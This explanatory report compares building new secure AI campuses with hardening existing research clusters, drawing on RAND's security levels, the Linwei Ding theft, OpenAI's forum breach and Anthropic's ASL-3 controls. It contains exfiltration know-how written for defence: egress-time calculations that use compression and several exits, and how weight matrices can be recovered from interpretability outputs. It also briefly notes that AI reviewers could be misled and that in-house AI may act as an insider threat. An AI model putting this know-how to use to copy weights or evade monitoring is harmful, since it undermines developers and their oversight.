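# Purpose-built secure AI campuses versus hardening existing AI research infrastructure

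## What is being protected, and against whom

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that train the most capable AI models do so in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, connected to the offices and laptops of researchers. A foreign intelligence service can try to steal these models. A developer that takes this threat seriously has two broad options: build new data centers and research networks designed to resist attack by a state, or harden the ones it already runs. A new site takes years to build, and the developer has to keep training models elsewhere in the meantime. Hardening can start immediately, but existing sites were not designed to resist a state, and some of the protections they lack may be impossible to add later.

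### What a developer holds

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, identified the weights as the thing most worth guarding because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million to train. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense and can run the model with only chips and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

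When not in use, the weights sit on storage servers. To train or run the model, engineers load them into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, usually many at a time. RAND counted five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, service to customers over the internet, and machines on which an outside organisation runs the model for itself. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said in her talk *Security* that some researchers still kept copies of the weights on their laptops as late as May 2025. She expected the habit to fade.

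Model weights are large, which helps the defender. In 2024, RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file, for example, in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about five years if the hardware let only 100 kilobits per second out of the system. Security engineers call such a cap an egress limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about it. Some called it an extremely useful tool, while others said it would be ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate use.

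Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are too small to be protected in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, counts among them a model's design and training recipe, the techniques that improve it after its main training, and the tricks that make it run faster or cheaper. An entire custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to about two megabytes, which could be sent out under the same 100-kilobit cap in less than three minutes. Many insights are far smaller, and participants in the study's workshop thought that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

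Insights are also scattered across code repositories, design documents, chat messages, slides, laptops and the heads of researchers and executives. Training code is their most complete written form. Some of it also runs next to the weights and can read them, so an attacker who alters the code may reach the weights without touching the storage servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the highest level of protection, adds two more assets to these. They are the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's output, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

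Whether stealing model weights or training methods does more harm depends on who steals them. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. A group without the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method could only sell it. But for a state that has all of these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, a method can be more useful than any single model because it improves every model the state trains afterwards. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of improvements would cut the computing power needed to about an eighth.

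### Five levels, five attackers

The protection needed depends on who might attack. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same attacker classes to the protection of insights.

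| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
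| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The numbers in the third row do not fit the insiders listed there. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND grouped the two because stopping either takes about the same investment.

The step from the fourth row to the fifth matters most for the choice between new and old sites. The budget rises a hundredfold to a billion dollars, and even that understates the attacker's resources. The operation's 1,000 people have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They also use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades and that the budget doesn't cover, including intercepted communications, agents with legal cover, and a stock of unreported software flaws. States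 ration such operations, though. RAND judged that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, and only a handful of the SL5 type. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if its models would be among the few things a great power wants most.

RAND listed increasingly strict measures for each level. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and requires everyone to use narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. At SL4 the developer no longer trusts software for the critical protections, including the cap on output, and builds them into hardware. SL5 requires that the weights, except for copies in production use, sit on a network with no connection to the outside world (an air gap). The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

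RAND is also less confident about its highest level. It says a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's attempts), but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attacker. RAND added in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts agreed closely about the lower levels and hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Informed people can therefore dispute a developer's claim that a site meets SL5. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but this was a personal estimate and is now well over a year old.

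Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a parallel series of security levels for insights. The top level includes isolated facilities for each sensitive area of research, no staff who cross between the most sensitive areas, no remote work and possibly living quarters on site. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

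### Why automated research raises the value of theft

For most of the history of large AI models, a thief could use or sell a stolen model, but it went out of date as the developer released better ones. A model that can do AI research is worth more because the thief can also run many copies of it as researchers to develop the next model. Stolen weights then have lasting value, as stolen methods do. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly give a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

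Anthropic publishes a measure of how far AI has taken over its own AI research. It rates each kind of research task on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where the AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels, according to an account by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company was therefore using its own product to grade that product, and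 the 26 percent measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. The rise within six months is harder to dismiss, unless the grading standard shifted over that period.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on its main internal research platform at any given moment. A state that stole the weights would gain a research workforce it did not have to train or recruit. Each agent needs accelerators to run on, so a state short of chips would get a smaller workforce.

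Automation also makes sabotage a concern alongside theft. A rival that is level with the leader, or already ahead, has little reason to steal but good reason to sabotage. Thiergart argued in her talk that a laboratory that loses weeks to sabotage just as automated research takes off might never catch up. A site therefore has to protect its models against tampering as well as copying.

The other effect helps the defender. RAND assumed in 2024 that commercial models must stay available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a model's value to come from research inside the company. Unlike a model serving customers, a model doing research can work behind an air gap. Isolation therefore sacrifices less than it seemed to in 2024, but only for models the developer keeps to itself. If the developer also sells access to the same model,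 a thief needs to steal only the connected copy that serves customers.

### Retrofit, security-built campus, hybrid

A retrofit adds protection to a building, network or codebase that is already in use. The developer might move its weights onto fewer servers, replace its staff's laptops or put guards and scanners at the doors of a data center it has rented for years. The changes have to fit the existing setup and be made while work continues.

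A purpose-built secure campus is a site whose owner planned the layout, supply chain, network and staffing to resist a state attacker before construction began. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is a published design for one that runs finished models but does not train new ones.

A hybrid of the two approaches puts a new secure enclave inside an existing site. A developer might strip one hall of a working data center, shield it, give it a separate network and move the weights in, leaving the rest of the site unchanged. This is attractive for protecting weights, which can be kept in one place, but it does much less for insights, which stay in the offices and laptops outside. The draft SL5 standard also has weight enclaves, isolated zones where the weights are used and only approved code runs, but it places them inside a wider network that must itself meet SL5 requirements. A hybrid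 with ordinary offices around the enclave lacks the protection of that wider network.

When a company calls a new AI campus "purpose-built", it usually means that engineers designed it for the workload. Accelerators draw far more electricity per rack than ordinary servers, give off correspondingly more heat, and work best packed close together because they exchange data constantly during training. The designers therefore arrange a very large power supply, pipe liquid coolant to the racks and lay out the halls for density. These features don't keep out spies, and a campus with all of them can still have walls that leak radio signals, unvetted construction crews and a network open to the internet. Rushing to get chips running can even weaken security, since checking contractors and components takes time. For security purposes, a newly opened AI campus without such precautions is an existing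 site, and protecting it is a retrofit.

### Five layers, replaced at different speeds

RAND warned that investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. Excellent encryption, for example, does not protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on an unprotected machine. It therefore makes sense to compare new and old sites layer by layer: building, chips, network, code and people. The layers also turn over at different rates, and a retrofit costs least when it is done as part of a replacement that was already due. The intervals below are rough and vary by company.

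The building here includes the walls, doors, guards, power and cooling plant, and any shielding against eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off. Owners keep the structure for decades and renew the plant inside it perhaps every 15 to 20 years. A developer that leaves out shielding during construction will not have a natural opportunity to add it for a long time.

Chips are replaced much sooner, typically after four to six years, and earlier where a developer wants the newest accelerators. That helps a retrofit, but features such as attestation, in which the chip produces cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it runs, have to be built into the silicon at the factory. Chip makers need years to design these features, so a buyer who wants them in the next generation has to ask well before placing the order.

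The network consists of cables, switches, encryption devices and the links between sites. Companies commonly replace the active equipment every five to ten years and leave the fiber in place for longer. Cutting a connection requires no new equipment, but it is difficult because people and programs have come to depend on it.

Code is harder to secure than it looks, because engineers change it every day but rarely replace all of it. The oldest parts can survive for a decade or more underneath everything written since. Much of a laboratory's security debt, the protection work it postponed for speed, builds up here.

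Employees stay for a few years on average, so a company can regularly raise its vetting standards as it hires. But departing researchers take what they remember with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the six routes of attack they added for insights, and their workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence (recruiting people, pressuring them or simply getting them to talk) above every other category of threat.

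## Existing research clusters and their security debt

Most of the leading AI laboratories began as small research groups whose members could see each other's work, and they expanded their computing clusters from there. Researchers want to test an idea the same day they have it, and every permission request delays them. The engineers who built the clusters therefore tended to choose whatever was faster. This was sensible while a model was worth little to a foreign state, but anyone retrofitting the clusters now has to undo many of those choices.

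### The parts of a research cluster

Laboratories publish little about their internal systems, and details differ between companies, but large research clusters tend to have the same main parts.

Shared storage holds the datasets, code, logs and models, and every machine in the cluster can reach it. A job can therefore start on whichever machine is free, and a researcher can share a result by sending a colleague the file's location. The laboratory postpones separating projects from each other, so an intruder who takes over one researcher's account can read much of what the others have stored.

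Some of the stored files are checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a training job saves at intervals so that researchers lose hours of work rather than weeks if a chip fails. Researchers often return to old checkpoints to compare them or start new experiments. Broad read access lets them do this without asking anyone, but it also lets any of their accounts copy the weights. Theft is also hard to detect, because a thief reading a few terabytes looks much like a researcher starting an experiment.

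Many researchers work in interactive notebooks, web pages in which they type a few lines of code, run them on a cluster machine and see the result immediately. Nobody can review the code first, because the researcher writes and runs it within a minute. A weight enclave runs only approved code, so researchers cannot work this way inside one.

The laboratory's own code relies on thousands of packages by outside programmers, which a single command downloads from the internet. This saves years of work, but the laboratory runs code that nobody there has read. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit that most AI researchers use. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could get the attacker's package instead of the real component. Once it ran, it sent out files from their home directories,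 including login keys. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software packages as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The drivers that operate the accelerators sit underneath the packages. They come from the chip vendor, run with the highest privileges on the machine, and depend on firmware that the laboratory usually can't inspect. Each server also has a management chip, a separate computer that lets a technician restart or reinstall the server remotely. An intruder who controls this chip can keep access even after all the software above it is reinstalled. Checking every server's firmware is slow, and laboratories in a hurry postpone it. A laboratory that hardens a cluster it has run for years therefore can't be sure that the cluster isn't already compromised.

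Laboratories also rent data halls, because renting provides capacity in months while a new building takes years. But the tenant of an existing building often had no say in who built it. The landlord's staff and contractors also hold keys, maintain the power and cooling, and may serve other tenants in the same building.

### How the debt grows

Avoiding any one of these shortcuts would have taken fairly little work at the start, but undoing it gets harder as people build on it. Suppose a laboratory lets all researchers read the weights, and its staff write ten new tools a month that open the files directly. After three years, 360 tools depend on that access. Restricting it would have taken a few days' work at the beginning, but would now break all 360 tools, and some of the people who wrote them have left the company.

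Usually nobody has a complete list of these tools either. Engineers often find the last ones by switching off the access and waiting to see who complains. Few managers will allow that during a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so the access stays open until the run ends, and by then the next run has started.

The accumulated complexity is a weakness because every additional component gives attackers another target. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that reaching SL5 requires radically simplifying the software used for training. She listed how to do this within one or two years as an open research problem.

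### Taking away direct access to the weights

RAND's SL3 rule that people reach the weights only through narrow interfaces shows what repayment involves. In a typical existing cluster, a researcher's program opens a checkpoint file and loads it into memory. Under the new rule, a service holds the weights, accepts requests and returns results. Changing the file permissions takes a minute. Before anyone can do that, engineers have to rewrite at least the following:

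- Training jobs, which save checkpoints and reload them after a crash. They need an identity and keys of their own, because researchers' accounts can no longer open the files, and they have to restart at night with nobody there to approve it.
- Evaluation scripts, which load a model to test it. They now have to send their questions to the service. Many tests score the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, so the service must return those as well as text.
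- Fine-tuning code, which starts from one checkpoint and produces another. The service has to keep the new weights too, and has to run training code that a researcher may have changed an hour ago.
- Conversion scripts, which compress a model or rearrange it for serving to customers. They read every weight and write a second complete copy.
- Debugging tools, which save the contents of memory when a job crashes. That memory contains weights.
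- Backup and synchronisation programs, which copy checkpoints between sites from administrator accounts.
- Interpretability tools, with which researchers study what happens inside a model.

Interpretability is probably the hardest item on this list. The basic operation in a layer of a model is to multiply an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, giving an output *y* = *Wx*. A researcher who studies the layer wants to see both *x* and *y*. But if *x* has *n* entries, then *n* linearly independent inputs and their outputs determine *W*. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs are the columns of *Y*, then *W* = *YX*⁻¹, apart from rounding errors. For *n* = 10,000, the inputs could come from a text of a few dozen pages. An interface that returns these values without restriction therefore lets a user recover the weights one matrix at a time.

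An egress limit would stop this, because the outputs are as large as the matrix itself, but it would also stop an honest researcher who needs the same volume of outputs. The alternative is to move the analysis code inside the enclave after someone has reviewed it, but then researchers could no longer try things out in a notebook.

The old and new routes have to run side by side during the changeover, possibly for months. A thief can use the old route until it closes, so the laboratory bears most of the cost before it gets any protection. The laboratory also has to find the copies of the weights that people made while access was open.

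### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, an employee took confidential files, but no model weights, without breaking in. Google hired Linwei Ding as an engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied text from the originals into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. The files covered Google's own accelerators (TPUs), its systems built from graphics processors (GPUs), a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

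Google took reasonable care by ordinary corporate standards. It logged file transfers, ran software to detect confidential data leaving the network, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. It also raised an alarm when an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. A colleague later admitted to scanning Ding's badge at a Google office, at Ding's request, while Ding was in China.

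Google noticed one later upload, which Ding made from China on December 2, 2023, and an investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which were in existing logs that nobody had connected with a theft, more than 19 months after the first upload.

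Prosecutors charged Ding with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in February 2025. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him on the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex.

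Access to the documents became an issue at the trial because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The indictment, by contrast, described access to the trade secrets as limited to employees whose jobs related to them. Both descriptions could be accurate for different files. The jury evidently found Google's measures reasonable, but a company can meet that legal standard without coming close to stopping a foreign intelligence service.

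Narrower access would have helped only in part. Ding's job entitled him to information about the data centers, but his own work concerned software for GPUs, and at least three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concerned TPUs. Controls on what a laptop user can copy and paste might have blocked the route through Apple Notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place such controls at the third of their five levels, the one meant for insiders and criminal groups. Google, one of the richest technology companies in the world, therefore either lacked protections well below the level meant for states or had them and failed to make them work.

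### The break-in at OpenAI's staff forum

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not make the breach public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

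Isolating the model weights would not have prevented the theft from OpenAI's internal forum. The forum was useful because researchers could describe unfinished ideas to colleagues on other teams, and the hacker wanted to read the same posts. OpenAI has since tightened internal access, but a company that secures its model storage without also securing its chat systems remains open to this kind of theft.

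Neither theft has been shown to involve a state. One thief was an insider whose link to the Chinese government a judge found unproven, and the other was apparently a lone hacker. States may still have stolen from AI developers without the public learning of it. The first case became public because Ding pitched his start-up on a stage, and the second because people talked to a newspaper. A competent intelligence service would avoid Ding's mistake, and its victim might never discover the theft, so nobody could leak it. The two cases are better evidence about defenders, because people with far fewer resources than a state obtained valuable material from two leading developers.

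### What it would take to contain insights

Ding's documents and OpenAI's forum posts both contained algorithmic insights or something close to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study appeared in July 2026, identified 44 ways to steal insights and found that most also apply to weights, though how much each one matters differs between the two. Pointing a camera at a screen can be enough to steal an insight, but it can't capture terabytes of weights, so in weight theft it is at most one step in a larger operation.

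Keeping weights off laptops, as SL2 requires, eliminates entire categories of attack. A laboratory can't apply the same rule to its research insights, because researchers need to write code, read design documents and talk to each other. Insights in code, in documents and in researchers' memories each need a different defense. Some of the smallest insights matter most, so a laboratory can't simply concentrate on protecting the largest.

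The study proposes compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work into areas and giving each person access only to what their own area needs. This starts informally at the second level. At the third, staff label documents by sensitivity and software enforces the labels. For an existing laboratory, this means going back through years of unlabelled or badly labelled documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape how the organisation works at the fourth and fifth.

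| Part of working life | Level 4 | Level 5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Remote work only from approved fixed locations | No remote work; possibly living quarters on site |
| Travel and private life | Strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, review of publications and social media | Further travel restrictions |
| Access | Two people together for highly sensitive insights | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check; nobody works across the top compartments |
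| Network | Air-gapped production networks for work on insights; no wireless in secure areas | Complete isolation for the most protected insights; physical procedures for moving data |
| Software and purchasing | No AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere; frequent hardware replacement | Formally verified system software; separate supply channels for different compartments |
| Building | Radio shielding and soundproof rooms | Hardened, accredited facilities, possibly several |

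The study does not estimate what these measures would cost, but it describes the time and disruption they would involve. Construction, accreditation and staff clearance for the fifth level can take years, and some of it may need government help. The rules also allow no exceptions, even when a critical system is down. The ban on working across compartments may be the most disruptive, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

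Twenty experts took part in the study's workshop and assessments, which is a fairly thin basis for detailed requirements. They disagreed about physical measures in particular. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The experts also disagreed about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity, though neither side denied the need for security or the loss.

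Thiergart said that extreme compartmentalisation, of the kind US secret programs use, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that hardly any leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert. If she is right, a developer that competes on research speed will not protect all its insights at the fifth level, whether it retrofits existing clusters or builds a new campus, though it might protect a handful of them that way.

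### Can AI make the debt cheap to repay?

Security debt has always been expensive to fix because skilled engineers had to do the work by hand. AI systems now write and check a great deal of code, which could change the comparison between old and new sites. If a laboratory can rewrite 360 tools in a week, a main argument for building a new site becomes much weaker.

The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is the best example in favour. It covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. A team would normally need many months to port that much code by hand. The training and evaluation code that contains much of a laboratory's security debt may well be smaller, although the outside packages it depends on are larger.

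AI systems have also become good at finding and fixing flaws. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fully automated systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. A few months earlier, as Thiergart mentioned in her talk, someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown vulnerability in the kernel of Linux, the operating system most AI clusters run on. Models have improved considerably since. A laboratory could plausibly have AI systems search its entire code base, including old code that no employee still understands, and fix the flaws they find.

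But a port is an unusually favourable task, because the program's behaviour should stay the same and engineers can check this by running the old and new versions on the same tests. Closing off access is supposed to change behaviour, so someone has to decide whether each tool that breaks was doing something legitimate, and existing tests can't settle that. Users also tend to run into missed bugs in an ordinary program, while a missed bug in a security boundary may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

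Review is also a bottleneck. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for code that guards weights, one person would need about 1,340 hours to check a port the size of Bun's. That is more than 33 full working weeks to review 11 days of output. The laboratory can have another AI system do the checking, which is probably good enough for most code. But this is risky against SL5 attackers, because a state that has found a way to mislead the reviewing model, or has tampered with it, can get a flaw past it repeatedly.

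Meanwhile, laboratories keep adding new code. The roughly 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main research platform at any moment presumably write tools and connect them to each other as human researchers do, but faster. Whether the security debt shrinks depends on how much of this effort the laboratory directs at fixing it, and the commercial incentives that produced the debt remain.

The AI systems also need access in order to help. An agent that repairs every program that reads weights has to see all of those programs and run them to test its repairs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code can reveal restricted information to people without permission to see it. Their fourth level rules out assistants hosted elsewhere. A developer can run its own model on its own machines, but should then treat the model as a possible insider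 threat, as Thiergart recommends for AI systems in general.

AI probably makes security debt in code much easier to fix, perhaps easy enough that old code is no longer a good reason to abandon an existing cluster. It helps much less with hardware, since rewriting code doesn't remove an implant from a management chip or add shielding to the walls of a rented building. It also doesn't settle who should have access. An AI system could quickly list which employees opened a given design document in the past year, and perhaps suggest removing everyone else's access. But managers would still have to tell thousands of people that they can no longer read what other teams are doing, and keep the restrictions in place the first time they delay a project.

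## Hardening a running laboratory: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than two years adding protection to clusters while their researchers kept using them. Anthropic has published far more about this work, including which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. The companies' documents show roughly which protections a laboratory can add in months and how much other work it has to interrupt to add them.

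### What Anthropic added in May 2025

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it set up in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. These levels rise with the harm a model could do, unlike RAND's similarly named levels (such as SL3), which rise with the strength of the attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes filters on what the model tells its users. It also covers theft, because a thief could run stolen weights on other machines without those filters.

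Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentioned more than 100 new security controls and described four of them in some detail:

- Two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- Software allow-lists. Employees' devices run only programs that the company has approved, which blocks much ordinary malware however it arrives.
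- Stricter code changes. In the most sensitive code repositories, engineers sign their changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps to review the routine ones.
- Egress limits. The network restricts how quickly data can leave the environments where the weights are.

An existing laboratory can introduce all four without a new building or new chips. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and said many of the measures were already in place. It activated the standard seven months later.

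According to Anthropic's record of its policy, the plans also included tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. This is close to RAND's SL3 rule about narrow interfaces, which requires engineers to rewrite training, evaluation and debugging code. Two-party control takes much less work because employees can still access the weights, though less often and with a colleague's knowledge, and most existing tools keep working.

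Anthropic's list of unfinished work in May 2025 started with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Such exceptions are typical of a retrofit. When a team's old tool can't meet a new rule, the team gets an exemption so that its work can continue, and someone has to remove the exemption later. Until then, an attacker who finds it can get around the rule.

### The attackers it left out

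Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets at once with known techniques. Anthropic did not design it to protect against states that specifically target the company, or against about ten other groups with resources close to a state's.

Anthropic also excluded what it calls sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The term is misleading because it depends on access rather than skill, so it includes an ordinary researcher who works with the weights every week. Two-party control should make theft harder for such a researcher, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls as a whole would stop one.

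Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that day, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard, and called the change minor. But the standard stopped covering threats from the people best placed to steal the weights, just as Anthropic was about to declare it met. Anthropic appears to have found that it could not yet defend against its own trusted staff and changed the text to match. That is more honest than claiming a protection it lacked, but it also shows that the name of a standard guarantees little when the company writes the standard itself.

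In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still left sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new attack methods out of scope, because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, the company added that no frontier developer meets that bar, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic can judge its own defenses better than its competitors', so its claim about them carries less weight, but none of them has publicly claimed to meet the bar.

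Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities improve along with AI models. Anthropic has also made it harder to misuse or imitate its models through its ordinary service, for example by checking customers more closely, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

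### How much time an egress limit buys

Anthropic regarded the egress limit as the most experimental of its new controls. Simple arithmetic shows how long it would delay a thief. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the network lets out *R* bits per second, copying them takes

*t* = 8*S* / *R* seconds,

since a byte has eight bits. Anthropic has not published its limits, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Weights of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave at 1 megabit per second. At 100 megabits per second they would take about 22 hours, and a thief could finish over a weekend. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", which lengthens these times in proportion.

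A thief has several ways to shorten them. If compression makes the weights *c* times smaller and the thief uses *k* exits at once, each with its own limit *R*, the time falls to

*t* = 8*S* / (*c* × *k* × *R*).

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. People who run models on cheap hardware routinely round the weights to 4 bits, which lowers the model's quality somewhat but usually leaves it very useful. That makes *c* equal to 4. The thief would need to run the rounding program inside the protected environment, and controls on what software may run there could prevent this.

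| Illustration, for one terabyte of weights | Time to copy |
|---|---|
| One exit at 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| The same exit, weights compressed fourfold | 23 days |
| Compressed fourfold, 20 exits at 1 megabit per second each | 28 hours |
| One exit at 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| The same exit, weights compressed fourfold | 5.6 hours |
| A link of 10 gigabits per second for copying between sites | 13 minutes |

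The third row shows why a limit has to apply to all exits together. This is difficult for a company whose models run in many places. Anthropic serves Claude directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A thief with a foothold in each of these systems could take a different part of the weights from each one, and perhaps nobody would add up the traffic.

The weakness in the last row is probably the more serious one. A developer has to copy its models from the cluster that trained them to the sites that serve customers. At 1 megabit per second each copy would take three months, so the developer needs a fast route that is exempt from the limit. A thief who gets a false destination approved on that route can have the weights in minutes. Anthropic has a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, and the egress limit depends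 on this control and the few people who can change it.

The limit on outbound data must also be high enough to carry customers' traffic. A service that sends out a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, produces 32 megabits per second of legitimate output. At that rate, a terabyte of data disguised as answers would leave in under three days. A cluster used only for research sends out much less and can have a much lower limit.

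Even a very low limit on outbound data only delays a thief, so it helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. Google needed more than 19 months to connect Linwei Ding's first upload with a theft, so a delay of 93 days would not have helped it. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it expected its limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not low enough then. The work had already given Anthropic a list of what data was leaving its systems and why, which its engineers needed to set any limit and which an old cluster usually lacks.

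### 150 engineers, from April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide hardening effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new model Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using AI agents on a scale the old access rules were not designed for, and it kept adding infrastructure.

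Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The post came out on August 31, after that summer's security incidents, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presented the reassignment as a new response to them.

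If the 150 engineers stayed for three months each, they put in about 37 years of work. Anthropic used that time to reduce its security debt by, among other things, retiring old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services, making internal services verify each other's identity, and improving the monitoring of individual machines.

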